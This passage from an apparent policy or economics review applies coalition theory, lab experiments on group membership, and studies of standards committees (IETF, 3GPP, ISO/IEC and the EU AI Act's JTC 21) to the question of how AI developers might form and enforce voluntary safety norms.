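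Suppose the norm costs most developers 2.5 to follow but costs one outsider 4, and anyone who follows no recognised norm loses 2. The outsider could copy the text and replace the expensive parts, which would reduce its cost to 2 and the benefit of its safeguards to 0.8. It could also write a new norm that costs 1.6 to follow, but setting up an organisation and winning recognition would cost another 3. Four allies would share that set-up cost and persuade more customers to accept the new norm.

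| Outsider's response | Loss avoided | Benefit from its own safeguards | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Fork | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Rival norm, alone | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | −2.8 |
| Rival norm, with four allies | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

This outsider would be worse off complying than doing nothing, which has a payoff of 0. It forks if it has no allies and writes a rival norm if it has four. A developer with the ordinary cost of 2.5 would comply, because it would gain 0.5. If only half of the outsider's customers accepted the fork, forking would avoid a loss of 1.0 instead of 1.5 and would no longer leave the outsider better off than doing nothing.

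The invented numbers illustrate which facts matter. An outsider forks the norm when it saves more by doing so than it loses in recognition and protection. Creating a rival norm also has a fixed cost, so an outsider usually needs allies or a state to pay for it. Raising the penalty for following no norm makes complying, forking and creating a rival norm more attractive compared with doing nothing, but it favours complying over the other two only to the extent that customers reject forks and rival norms.

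One example comes from the US market for green buildings, where LEED, a tiered label run by a non-profit, restricts certain plastics and forest products. The restrictions are costly mainly for the makers of those materials. According to Fischer and Lyon's *Competing Environmental Labels*, a coalition of industry groups attacked LEED over the restrictions and promoted a weaker standard, Green Globes.

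### Close rivals and the two Unix camps

The ten developers are identical, so the model cannot predict which three will form the coalition. Real firms care who the other members are. In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995) assumed that a firm prefers a large alliance but dislikes sharing it with rivals, especially close ones. They predicted that firms would settle into alliances where no single firm gains by switching sides.

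A small example with invented numbers shows how this produces a split. Two large computer makers, each of size 4, are close rivals. Two small firms, each of size 1, compete with nobody. A firm's payoff from an alliance is its own size plus the sizes of the other members, with a close rival's size subtracted instead of added.

If all four share one alliance, each large firm gets 4 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 2. Either would do better alone, with 4, so the alliance breaks up. Both small firms then join the same large firm, where each gets 6, compared with 5 if it moved to the other large firm. The theory can't predict which large firm they will join. If the small firms are also close rivals, they separate, and each large firm ends up with one small ally.

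Axelrod and colleagues tested the theory on nine computer companies that chose sides in 1988 over Unix, an operating system. AT&T, which owned Unix, and Sun Microsystems backed an alliance called Unix International. IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard helped found the opposing Open Software Foundation. One of the line-ups the theory predicted came close to the real camps but misplaced at least one firm. Nine firms can fall into two camps in 256 ways, so a close match is some evidence for the theory. But this is a single case, the researchers already knew the outcome, and they had to judge which firms were close rivals.

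The theory fits the Frontier Model Forum less well, because its four founders included some of the closest competitors in AI. Rivalry may instead bring firms together when they set safety norms. A developer that delays a release for testing loses customers mostly to its closest competitors, so it most wants those firms to follow the same rule.

### Choosing a friendly forum

A firm that has written a norm often needs another body to endorse it, and can choose which one to ask. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this choice in three stages. The sponsor of a standard picks a certifier, which may be a consortium or a formal body. The certifier studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt the standard. A tougher certifier is less likely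 to approve, but its approval persuades users more.

Suppose buyers will rely on a safety norm only if they are at least 75% sure it is sound. The sponsor doesn't know whether the norm is sound. Every certifier approves all sound norms, and the friendlier ones also approve some unsound ones.

- **Buyers start 60% sure.** The sponsor can use a certifier that approves half of all unsound norms. It has an 80% chance of approval, and approval makes buyers exactly 75% sure. A certifier that approves no unsound norms would cut the chance to 60%.
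- **Buyers start 40% sure.** The certifier can approve only two in nine unsound norms if its endorsement is to persuade anyone. The chance of approval falls to 53%.
- **Buyers start 75% sure or more.** The sponsor needs no certifier.

The sponsor thus looks for the friendliest certifier that buyers still believe. Lerner and Tirole conclude that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users, for example on price. Chiao and colleagues found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that the rules of real organisations fit this pattern.

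A well-known AI developer could probably get its norm accepted through a consortium of its peers, while a little-known one might have to accept an outside audit or go to a stricter body. The companies that buyers trust most would then face the least scrutiny, which is reasonable only if buyers can judge how safe a developer is before any certifier has examined it.

The model also suggests why a consortium might admit users. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) shows that, in a static setting, a standards organisation certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Closeness to users makes its endorsement more trustworthy but may drive sponsors away. If sponsors can turn to another forum, a consortium that tightens its rules may simply send weaker proposals there.

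Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can do little to improve matters when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the standard is attractive. Neither finding applies easily to AI safety, because users in their model decide for themselves whether to rely on an endorsement, while a bystander harmed by an unsafe AI system has no such choice.

### When a rival label helps and when it hurts

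A more lenient norm may attract developers that would otherwise do nothing, but it may also attract those that would have met the stricter norm. Fischer and Lyon model both effects for two environmental labels, one from a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and one from an industry association.

Firms in the model differ in how much an environmental improvement costs them. Buyers pay more for a greener product but cannot tell how green it is without a label. A firm earns a label when the extra price exceeds its cost of meeting the standard. The NGO chooses a standard to maximise total improvement, and the industry association chooses one to maximise the industry's profits. When only one of them offers a label, the standard is stricter if the NGO sets it, for most common distributions of costs.

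In the worked example, the cost of one unit of improvement is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 across firms. A product with s units of improvement sells for an extra ln(1 + s). The last column multiplies strictness by the share of firms.

| Labels on offer | Strictness | Share of firms | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry only | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
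| Both: NGO label | 9.00 | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Both: industry label | 1.53 | 42.3% | 0.65 |

When the industry label is added alongside the NGO's, the share of firms with any label rises from about 16% to 51%. Total improvement stays at 1.40, because the firms that switch to the weaker label cancel out the gains from new participants. Judging the labels by coverage alone would therefore overstate the benefit of adding the second one. The industry association also makes its label weaker than it would without a competitor, since the firms with the lowest costs have already gone to the NGO.

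The exact balance comes from spreading costs evenly. With other distributions, the total can go either way:

- **A rival label tends to help when a few specialists can improve cheaply and most firms can't.** The NGO can then keep a strict standard for the specialists, while the industry label picks up some of the rest.
- **It tends to hurt when most firms have similar costs.** The two labels compete for the same firms, and this drives standards down.
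- **It also tends to hurt when most firms can improve cheaply and a few lag behind.** A single strict label would have covered most of the industry anyway.

Total improvement also depends on how the NGO responds. In simulations by Fischer and Lyon, it always fell when the NGO relaxed its standard to win firms back, but it did not always rise when the NGO tightened the standard. Industry profits rose in every simulation, so an industry's enthusiasm for a second label is weak evidence that the label does any good.

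Fischer and Lyon suggest that competition between labels may be useful early on, when only a few firms know how to improve cheaply, and harmful once that knowledge has spread. If AI safety follows the same path, a lenient rival norm would do more good now than in a few years, when most developers could meet the strict one.

The model may not apply well to AI because it assumes that buyers understand each label and pay for what it stands for. Fischer and Lyon cite work by Harbaugh and colleagues in which uncertainty about how strict the labels are makes all of them less valuable. Most buyers of AI services would struggle to compare two companies' thresholds for dangerous abilities. Adding up improvements across firms also has the same weakness as counting developer-days. If one careless developer could cause most of the harm, a weak label that it accepts may do more good than a strict one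 that it ignores.

### Why compatibility standards spread differently

The ten-developer example gives a different result for a compatibility standard, which benefits only its adopters. With the same numbers, three adopters still gain 0.5 each, but a fourth developer would gain 1.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins, and the other six follow. The safety norm stops at three members unless something penalises outsiders.

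As a compatibility coalition grows, outsiders can reach less of the market. *Standards Coalitions Formation and Market Structure in Network Industries* (Economides and Skrzypacz, 2002) models this case, with firms first choosing a standards coalition and then competing in the market. Products that share a standard are closer substitutes, which gives firms a reason not to join a coalition. The simple example leaves this reason out. Firms may therefore form two or more coalitions instead of one.

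A split over compatibility hurts the firms on both sides, which gives them a reason to end it. The Open Software Foundation and Unix International, for example, merged in 1994. A split over safety creates no such pressure, because developers under the weaker norm benefit from the caution of those under the stricter one, and their products work just as well. Developers also have less to lose by altering a testing rule than by altering a data format. Altering the format may cut their products off from everyone else's, whereas altering the rule loses them only the approval of people who notice.

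Shared test methods and reporting formats are an exception, because they are partly compatibility standards. Developers that disagree about how much risk is acceptable might still agree on how to measure it. Rival consortia could then converge on test methods while keeping different risk thresholds.

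## Experiments on joining, excluding and choosing between groups

In the coalition models, a firm joins or leaves according to its own payoff. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. They also avoid much of the selection effect found in real consortia, because the researcher decides who plays under which membership rules. In one experiment, standards professionals chose between hypothetical SSOs. In the others, volunteers played games for small sums of money. No AI developers took part in any of the experiments.

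### What professionals look for in a standards body

Wiegmann, Eggers and colleagues (2022), in *Competing Standard-Setting Organizations*, recruited 141 people who work on standards for the Internet of Things (connected devices). Each person saw eight sets of four hypothetical standard-setting organizations and picked one from each set. The organizations differed in eight attributes, and the 1,128 choices show how much each attribute mattered.

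| Attribute | Options | Preferred on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of taking part | $15,000 or $90,000 | $15,000 | 26% |
| Time to develop a standard | 1 or 3 years | 1 year | 18% |
| Breadth of membership | Mainly the respondent's own industry; all affected industries; all of them plus government bodies | All industries plus government bodies | 16% |
| Voting rights | Equal, or dependent on fees paid | Equal | 14% |
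| Patent licensing by members | Free; on fair and reasonable terms; no rule | Fair and reasonable terms | 11% |
| Charge for using the standard | Yes or no | No | 8% |
| Members the respondent has worked with | None or one-third | One-third | 5% |
| Entry criteria for new members | Yes or no | No clear preference | 2% |

An attribute's weight is the gap in appeal between its best and worst options, divided by the sum of the gaps for all eight attributes. The membership base (breadth and earlier collaboration) accounts for about 21% of the total weight, the rules for 35%, and cost and time for 44%. These shares depend partly on the options offered. Cost would presumably have mattered less if the more expensive SSO had cost twice as much as the cheaper one instead of six times as much.

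The broadest option was the most popular, although Wiegmann and colleagues had expected breadth to help only up to a point, because each new kind of member dilutes the influence of the others. Even large firms preferred equal votes, though the researchers had expected them to favour a system in which higher fees buy more votes. The respondents valued openness more, and influence less, than earlier research suggested. However, they gave up nothing by favouring openness in a questionnaire, and those recruited through consortia showed no preference for equal votes.

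The estimates imply that about 60% of respondents would choose the SSO with the broadest membership over the one with the narrowest if the two were otherwise identical. That share would fall to about 44% if the broad SSO cost $90,000 and the narrow one $15,000. The split would be almost even if they cost the same but the broad one took three years and the narrow one a year. A new AI body would therefore gain little appeal from admitting many kinds of members if doing so made it slow.

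Entry criteria barely mattered on average because some groups of respondents liked them and others didn't. They carried about 20% of the weight for smaller information-technology firms in consortia, but only nine respondents belonged to that group. Government members made an SSO more attractive to smaller firms but made no clear difference to firms with more than 5,000 employees. A consortium that mainly wants the largest AI developers may therefore attract few more of them by inviting public agencies.

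The respondents had to choose one of the four SSOs in each set, so the experiment can't show whether a reluctant developer would join any AI safety body. All the respondents already took part in standard-setting, over half were German, and the scenario concerned compatibility standards, which firms usually want to exist. The experiment also didn't measure what norms an SSO with a given membership would write.

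### Expelling members who contribute too little

The other experiments use a public-goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows and pays out equally to everyone in the group. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups of 16 Brown University undergraduates played for 15 periods. Each player had 10 experimental dollars per period, and each dollar in the fund paid 0.20 to each of the 16 players. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 per period, and if nobody contributed, each ended with 10. A player who kept the 10 while the other 15 contributed everything earned 40.

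In the ordinary game, average contributions fell from 67% of the players' money in the first period to 8% in the last. In another version, players could see what each member had contributed and vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted to expel a member, that person moved permanently to a second group, where players had only 5 dollars per period and no longer shared in the first group's fund.

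With expulsion, contributions rose from 83% in the first period to nearly 98% by the twelfth. Experience might explain some of the rise, since these players had already played the ordinary game, but players who faced expulsion in their first game started at 87% and then mostly stayed above 90%. Depending on the session, groups expelled an average of one to five members. Average earnings, including those of the expelled players, were higher than in the ordinary game.

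Members who stayed contributed more, so the removal of the worst members does not fully explain why the groups improved. Of the 52 players who played both versions and were never expelled, 51 contributed more under the threat of expulsion, and the other contributed everything in both. Players who received a few votes for expulsion but stayed in the group tended to raise their next contribution. The power to expel members can therefore change how they behave, though this is harder to establish for real consortia.

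Contributions dropped sharply in the final period, when members could no longer expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that relying on the threat of expulsion kept players from learning to trust each other. In Lowen and Schmitt (2013), *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, the prospect of a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions in the rounds before it. The Frontier Model Forum's published criteria contain no comparable threat.

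Members can also use expulsion votes against high contributors. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, describe an experiment by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues with groups of six, in which voting was free and expelled players lost all access to the group's activities. Contributions reached about 80% to 85% of the players' money, but some low contributors voted against high ones. In a consortium where most members want a lenient norm, they could use the same power to expel a member that asks for a strict one.

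Expelling a careless AI developer would probably work less well than expelling a player. Most expelled players soon stopped contributing, but this did no further harm to their old group. A developer that stopped testing its models after expulsion could still cause an accident that hurt everyone.

### Screening newcomers

When anyone can enter a group, low contributors tend to follow high ones. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which nine players could move between groups or found new ones over 30 rounds. Groups with high contributions attracted newcomers, some of whom contributed little. Contributions then fell, and the original contributors left to start again elsewhere.

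Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009), in *Coming and going*, compared three rules for moving between groups: players could move freely, needed their new group's approval to enter, or needed their old group's approval to leave. Players contributed to their group's common fund, and each member's benefit from it fell if the group became too crowded. When entry required approval, players contributed more for a given group size, groups came closer to the best size, and some players earned more on average than under the other rules.

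An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in 2008, had no crowding. Twelve players could move between groups for 20 periods, and all would have earned the most in a single group. Each player's most profitable contribution was 3 whatever the others did, so contributing more was a sacrifice. Guido and colleagues recount that a majority vote on entry produced the highest contributions, because players rejected by a group gave more until a group accepted them. But it also produced small groups, and average earnings were lower than under either of the other rules.

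This is fairly direct evidence of a trade-off between strictness and coverage. Selective groups got more from each member but left too many people out. Safety is closer to the version of the game without crowding, because one more careful developer doesn't make the others less safe. But rejected players had reason to improve because the benefits in these games stayed inside each group. A rejected AI developer would have the same reason only if membership brought something the consortium could withhold, such as information about threats or a label that customers value.

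A group can also screen applicants without a vote by requiring them to give something up to join. In an experiment by Brekke and colleagues, players formed groups of three and chose between a type that paid each member a bonus and a type that gave the same sum to the Red Cross. Players who had contributed more in an earlier game tended to choose the charitable type, where contributions stayed higher and more stable. The entry condition attracted cooperative people, so it did not have to make anyone more cooperative. The Frontier Model Forum's safety criteria could select members in the same way.

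Letting people choose their own groups is not enough to get this result. Guido and colleagues also combined data from many experiments and found no difference in cooperation between groups formed by players and groups formed by the experimenter. Contributors were no more likely to end up with other contributors when players formed the groups. A membership rule seems to help when it keeps low contributors out or gives them a reason to contribute more.

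### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

Coalition theory predicts that a few players will cooperate while the others enjoy the benefits. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested this with groups of four who played together for 20 rounds. In each round, players received 20 points and said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points to a shared fund. Those who were willing then voted on whether to create it, and the vote had to be unanimous. Players outside the organisation could contribute nothing and still receive a full share of the fund.

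Each point in the fund returned 0.4 points to every player in one version and 0.65 in the other. Members of the organisation shared its total cost of 2 points. The table shows the payoffs when outsiders contribute nothing, and how often willing players went ahead.

| Return per point | Willing players | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36.0 | 3% |
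| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44.0 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59.0 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

A player gets 20 if nobody in the group contributes. In theory, three players should therefore cooperate when the return is 0.4, and two when it is 0.65. Instead, most groups refused an organisation that left someone out. Of the organisations they created, 83% included all four players when the return was 0.4, and 68% did when it was 0.65.

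Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal payoffs. That is plausible, but players lost less by refusing than the table suggests. In the low-return version, players contributed 4.2 points on average even without an organisation, which gave each about 22.5 points. A three-member organisation would have added less than one point for each member. In the high-return version, average contributions of 8.5 without an organisation gave each player about 33.6 points, so a two-member organisation would usually have left its members worse off. A three-member organisation would have added almost 5 points for each member, yet willing players rejected it 63% of the time. Since the same four people met for 20 rounds, some may have refused in order to make the fourth join later.

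The option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the low-return version. In the high-return version they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When high-return groups failed to agree, they contributed 8.5 points, less than the 12.4 in groups without the option. The evidence for this drop is weaker, but it suggests that a failed attempt to form an organisation may damage existing cooperation.

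So one outsider can stop a norm from forming. Fairness may matter less to companies than to laboratory volunteers, but competition with outsiders gives a developer another reason to refuse. The experiment gave each willing player a veto. A consortium that lets a few firms proceed without the rest avoids that obstacle, but those firms must still accept the unequal result.

Exclusion worked in Cinyabuguma's experiment because outsiders lost access to the common fund. In Kosfeld's experiment, outsiders kept that access and earned more than the members, so cooperators resisted going ahead without them. AI safety resembles Kosfeld's game when the benefit is avoiding accidents, and Cinyabuguma's only when a consortium can keep the benefits to its members.

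### Choosing between a strict group and a lax one

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach that first appeared in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between two groups and then decided how much to contribute. Members of one group could pay to reward or punish each other, and a punisher paid 1 unit of money to take 3 from another member. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

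Only about a third of the players chose the group with sanctions in the first round. Free riders (players who contributed very little) made up 5% of that group and 44% of the other. Early members of the group with sanctions punished free riders heavily, which was expensive for both sides. But as contributions collapsed in the group without sanctions, its members moved to the other. By the end nearly everyone was there and contributed all their money, and punishment had become rare. Former free riders changed their behaviour after moving, so sorting alone cannot explain the result.

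The original experiment had only 84 participants, in seven groups of 12 at one laboratory. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design exactly with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories. Gürerk's later experiments separated rewards from punishments. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. Contributions declined in a group that could only reward, because rewards mostly went to people who already contributed. Telling new players how earlier games had ended made them less reluctant to join the punishing group and reduced the early losses.

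A strict group may need less punishment if its members can discuss what they expect of each other. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), players could move between groups and try to agree on appropriate behaviour, and sanctions then worked without much costly punishment. Consortia give their members many opportunities for such discussion.

Despite these results, a strict AI consortium might not win members from a lenient one. In Fischer and Lyon's model of environmental labels, a lenient label took firms from the strict one. The results differ because each group in Gürerk's experiment kept the proceeds of its own fund, so free riders who gathered in one group soon had nobody to exploit. Developers in a lenient consortium would still benefit from the strict one's precautions, so they would feel much less pressure to move.

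### Hidden conduct and unequal members

Players in most of these games could see what others had contributed. Nicklisch and colleagues varied how accurate this information was in an experiment that Guido and colleagues describe. Players chose between a group without punishment, one where members punished each other, and one where a randomly chosen member did all the punishing. When they could see contributions accurately, most chose the group where members punished each other. When the information was right 90% of the time, the three groups were about equally popular. When it was right only half the time, most players chose the group without punishment.

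Even a careful person has reason to avoid a group that may punish people by mistake. AI developers see little of each other's internal testing, so a consortium with penalties may struggle to attract even careful developers. Reliable outside audits might therefore help a consortium recruit members as well as enforce its rules.

The players also had equal stakes, which makes it easier to threaten expulsion. In the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, expelled players had contributed about $6 on average in their last period. Removing one of them cost each remaining member about $1.20 per period in lost income, plus a one-off charge of $0.25 for those who had voted for it. In an AI consortium, one firm may train the most capable model and pay a large share of the costs. Expelling that firm would free it from the norm and leave the others with less money and expertise, so it has much less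 reason to fear the vote than a small member does.

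## Statistical studies and surveys of standards committees

Standards bodies often keep records of who attended their meetings, who wrote each draft and how long members took to agree. Researchers can use these records to study firms with real money at stake, but they cannot assign people to committees as they could in an experiment.

Statistical studies and surveys of standards committees measure three things that people often confuse: presence (who takes part), influence (whose wishes carry weight in the decisions), and effect on the text (whether the committee adopted a different standard from the one it would have adopted with other members). A company can send ten engineers to every meeting and still lose every argument, and even a company that wins every argument can have no effect on the text if the other members already wanted the same wording.

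### Commercial participation and delay at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began as a small community of academic and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, the share of participants from the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) asked whether this shift slowed agreement.

In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors one technology. In every round, members pay to take part and try to improve their proposals. The member with the best proposal then asks the others to accept it, perhaps offering a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence in return. If anyone refuses, the committee meets again. Some waiting is useful because the technology improves. But the winner also gains privately, since rivals may have to redesign their products or pay royalties, so the losers have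 a reason to hold out.

Suppose that adopting firm A's proposal now is worth 10 to A and 4 to firm B, while each expects 6 from waiting. Agreeing now is then worth 14 in total, compared with 12 for waiting. If B gained as much from a concession as A gave up, A could concede 2, leaving A with 8 and B with 6, and they would agree. Now suppose B gains only a third of what A gives up. A must then give up 6 to raise B's share by 2, which leaves A with 4. A would rather wait, so the committee delays an agreement that is worth more to the two firms in total.

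In the model, delay becomes excessive only when members gain privately from winning and are hurt by conceding. Adding a member can lengthen or shorten the delay. In a very large committee, each member has so little chance of winning the next round that it gains little by holding out.

To test the model, Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial participation as "suit-share", the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before a draft appeared.

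A simple comparison of groups could mislead, because the more commercial ones may also have worked on harder problems. To address this, Simcoe compared two kinds of IETF document. Standards specify what a product must do, while informational and experimental documents carry no endorsement. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a complex technology should delay both, but only standards create winners and losers. Simcoe therefore measured how much more standards slowed than the other documents did as suit-share rose.

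Each extra percentage point of suit-share added 7.8 days. The average share rose by 30 points over the period, so commercialisation added nearly eight months to a process that took a little over two years for the average standard. Other ways of making the comparison gave different figures:

| Comparison | Added days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| All published documents (main estimate) | 7.8 |
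| Standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| Similar documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| Allowing for drafts that changed track | 12.3 |
| Standards alone | 4.2 |

If authors who met resistance settled for publishing a proposed standard as an informational document, that would hide some of the conflict. To account for this, Simcoe inferred authors' original intentions from words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft. The resulting estimate, 12.3, is much less precise than the others.

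The main estimate also depends on the comparison group. For each one-point rise in suit-share, standards took about 4.5 days longer and the other documents about 3.3 days less. Simcoe's estimate of 7.8 days combines the two, on the assumption that standards would have sped up by the same amount if nobody had fought over them. Without that assumption, the estimate is 4.5 days per point, or about four and a half months over the whole period.

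Academic and non-profit authors, like commercial members, were a source of delay. When a draft had one, the gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade, since they could not swap patent licences or return a favour on another standard. This evidence is weaker, because when drafts were compared within the same working group, the difference shrank to three months and could have been due to chance. If Simcoe's explanation is right, a consortium that adds independent experts should expect slower agreement unless it also gives them something to bargain with.

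### Why slower agreement does not mean weaker standards

In Simcoe's model, members who hold out also insist on better technology before they agree, so conflict can improve a standard while delaying it. This can happen if outside constraints, such as competition law, make concessions difficult. If members reach agreement by adding everyone's favourite features, the delay may do little to improve the standard. Simcoe found in earlier drafts of the study that slower standards attracted more citations, but an important standard may attract both more argument and more citations.

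A safety norm's quality in this sense is different from its strictness. Two developers that both want a lenient testing rule could agree on it in a week, while a committee that includes their critics might argue for two years and end with either a strict rule or one that requires little. Simcoe's figures would measure only the time taken, not the strictness of the rule.

Delay still leaves models untested when developers follow no rule in the meantime. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, and a consortium can either agree on 45 days of testing now or negotiate for eight months and agree on 60. The developer releases two untested models during the longer negotiation. The 60-day rule then needs six more releases, or two years, to produce as much total testing as the 45-day rule.

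### Who does the drafting in wireless standards

A consortium may have many members but few that draft its standards. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which develops mobile-phone standards, had 338 members in 2000. Only 62 firms joined any of the small committees that drafted its specifications. *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2013) studied how 44 of these firms chose among the committees of one technical group between 2000 and 2003. A typical committee had about six firms from two or three industries.

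On average, a firm joined about 12% of the committees open to it. Each partner it had not worked with before lowered its chance of joining by about 11 percentage points, while each additional firm it could reach through those partners raised the chance by just under one point. Firms thus preferred partners they had worked with before, but were more willing to work with new ones who had many connections. They were also more likely to join when their patents covered different technologies from those of the firm that proposed the work, which suggests that they joined more to learn than to watch close rivals.

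A newcomer to such a body has few connections, so established firms have little reason to join a committee it proposes. Membership rules don't create this problem, and AI consortia could have it too if small groups of companies that already know each other write the first drafts.

A firm can do well in standard-setting without joining many drafting committees. Qualcomm told 3GPP's members that it held more than 200 patents potentially essential to the standard, yet it joined fewer drafting committees than the average firm in Bar and Leiponen's study. The study explains who chose to take part, but it does not test whether different participants would have written different specifications.

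Leiponen's *Competing through cooperation* comes closer to measuring influence. Firms that took part in outside technical consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications, and firms that became central in the committees could then influence the outcome further. A private consortium can therefore strengthen its members' position in a more open body. By the same logic, an AI developer that a consortium turns away might also have less influence in the formal committees. Selection may explain some of the pattern, though, because a firm that cares a lot about a standard has reason to join every body that discusses it.

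### Who becomes chair

The chair of a working group coordinates its work, decides which technical contributions to accept, and judges when the group has reached consensus. Chairs are supposed to be neutral, but most work for a company with an interest in the result. The head of the US cybersecurity agency warned in Senate testimony that employees of Chinese companies who hold such posts could favour their employers' technology.

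For *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) assembled records on 43,209 people at 3GPP and the IETF to find out what helps people win leadership positions. Experience and technical expertise mattered most at both organizations. Working for one of the leading companies also improved a person's chances at the IETF, but made no significant difference at 3GPP.

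The formal rules would lead one to expect the opposite, since people take part in the IETF as individuals but openly represent their employers at 3GPP. Baron and Kanevskaia infer that admitting any interested individual may limit company influence less than balancing the interests represented. The comparison covers just two organisations, which differ in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

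Company money can matter even though experience is important, because someone has to pay for years of travel and meetings, and a firm that lacks an experienced candidate can hire one. The research centre behind the study has received money from Qualcomm and Intel. A count of chairs can show only who had the power to steer a group, not how they used it.

### Testing the forum-shopping model

In Lerner and Tirole's model, the sponsor of an attractive standard picks a friendly certifier and concedes little. Chiao and colleagues tested this prediction in 2007 on about 60 standard-setting organisations, mostly in information technology and telecommunications. They measured how far each organisation favoured technology sponsors over users and compared this with the concessions its rules required, such as free licensing of patents.

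Chiao and colleagues found two results that fit the model. Organisations that leaned towards sponsors required fewer concessions, including when compared with others in the same industry. How far organisations leaned towards sponsors also varied with the maturity of their technical field, which the researchers used as a rough sign of how attractive the organisations' standards were.

The first pattern was weaker in fields with few organisations to choose from, as Chiao and colleagues had also predicted. In such fields, a body that favours users may require little of sponsors in order to attract strong technologies, while one that favours sponsors may have to require a lot before users will accept the weak technologies it endorses. AI developers have few safety bodies to choose from, so a consortium's friendliness to developers may be a poor guide to how demanding its rules are.

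Chiao and colleagues' sample has gaps because they built it from existing lists and could include only organisations that had survived and would disclose their patent policies. They also studied the organisations' rules rather than the standards they produced, and a body that asks sponsors for free licences might still publish a poor standard.

### Early information and a single national voice

Surveys can measure influence more directly by asking firms whether they got what they wanted. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about the international product standards that ISO and IEC write. European firms tended to hear about new proposals earlier than American firms and to report more success in shaping them.

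Büthe and Mattli explain this by how countries organise standard-setting at home. In a typical European country, one national body heads a hierarchy, passes on news from ISO and IEC, and settles on a national position. In the United States, hundreds of organisations write standards and compete with each other, so firms may learn of a proposal late and send conflicting messages about it. A committee becomes harder to persuade once its members have put work into a draft, so a firm that arrives for the final vote can do little more than accept or reject the text.

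American economic power cannot easily explain the result, because Büthe and Mattli found the reverse in financial reporting. American interests had the advantage there, where the United States had a single dominant standard-setter and Europe was fragmented. However, the surveys record what managers believed about their influence, and a firm may take credit for wording that a committee would have chosen anyway.

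*Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting* (Alshadafan, 2023) used two decades of data on the IEC and found that a country's strength in electrical technology helped to explain its participation, in addition to its general economic power. China now participates as much as the most active members, but most developing countries still play a marginal role despite the IEC's attempts to become more inclusive.

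### Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act

Membership is unusually important in JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. It is writing standards for the high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act covers. If the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary but will usually be the easiest way to comply.

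CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's participants. The best available count comes from *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its researchers searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they worked on the committee.

| Type of organisation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
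| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM each had four. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The headline figure of 55% for business's share of the committee counts both companies and consultancies. Consultants need not publicly declare their clients, so some may be working for a public body or a small firm. The method also misses members who do not advertise their committee work, and company staff and consultants may be especially likely to advertise theirs. If the committee actually had 300 members and business employed 40% of those the search missed, business's overall share would fall to 47%, short of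 a majority.

The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct commits people at meetings to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The European Commission (2025) did reply, calling inclusiveness a priority. In the passages Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, the Commission accepted that most participants come from industry and said this was natural for highly technical standards. It also said that civil society clearly had more experts on the committee than in work on other safety laws.

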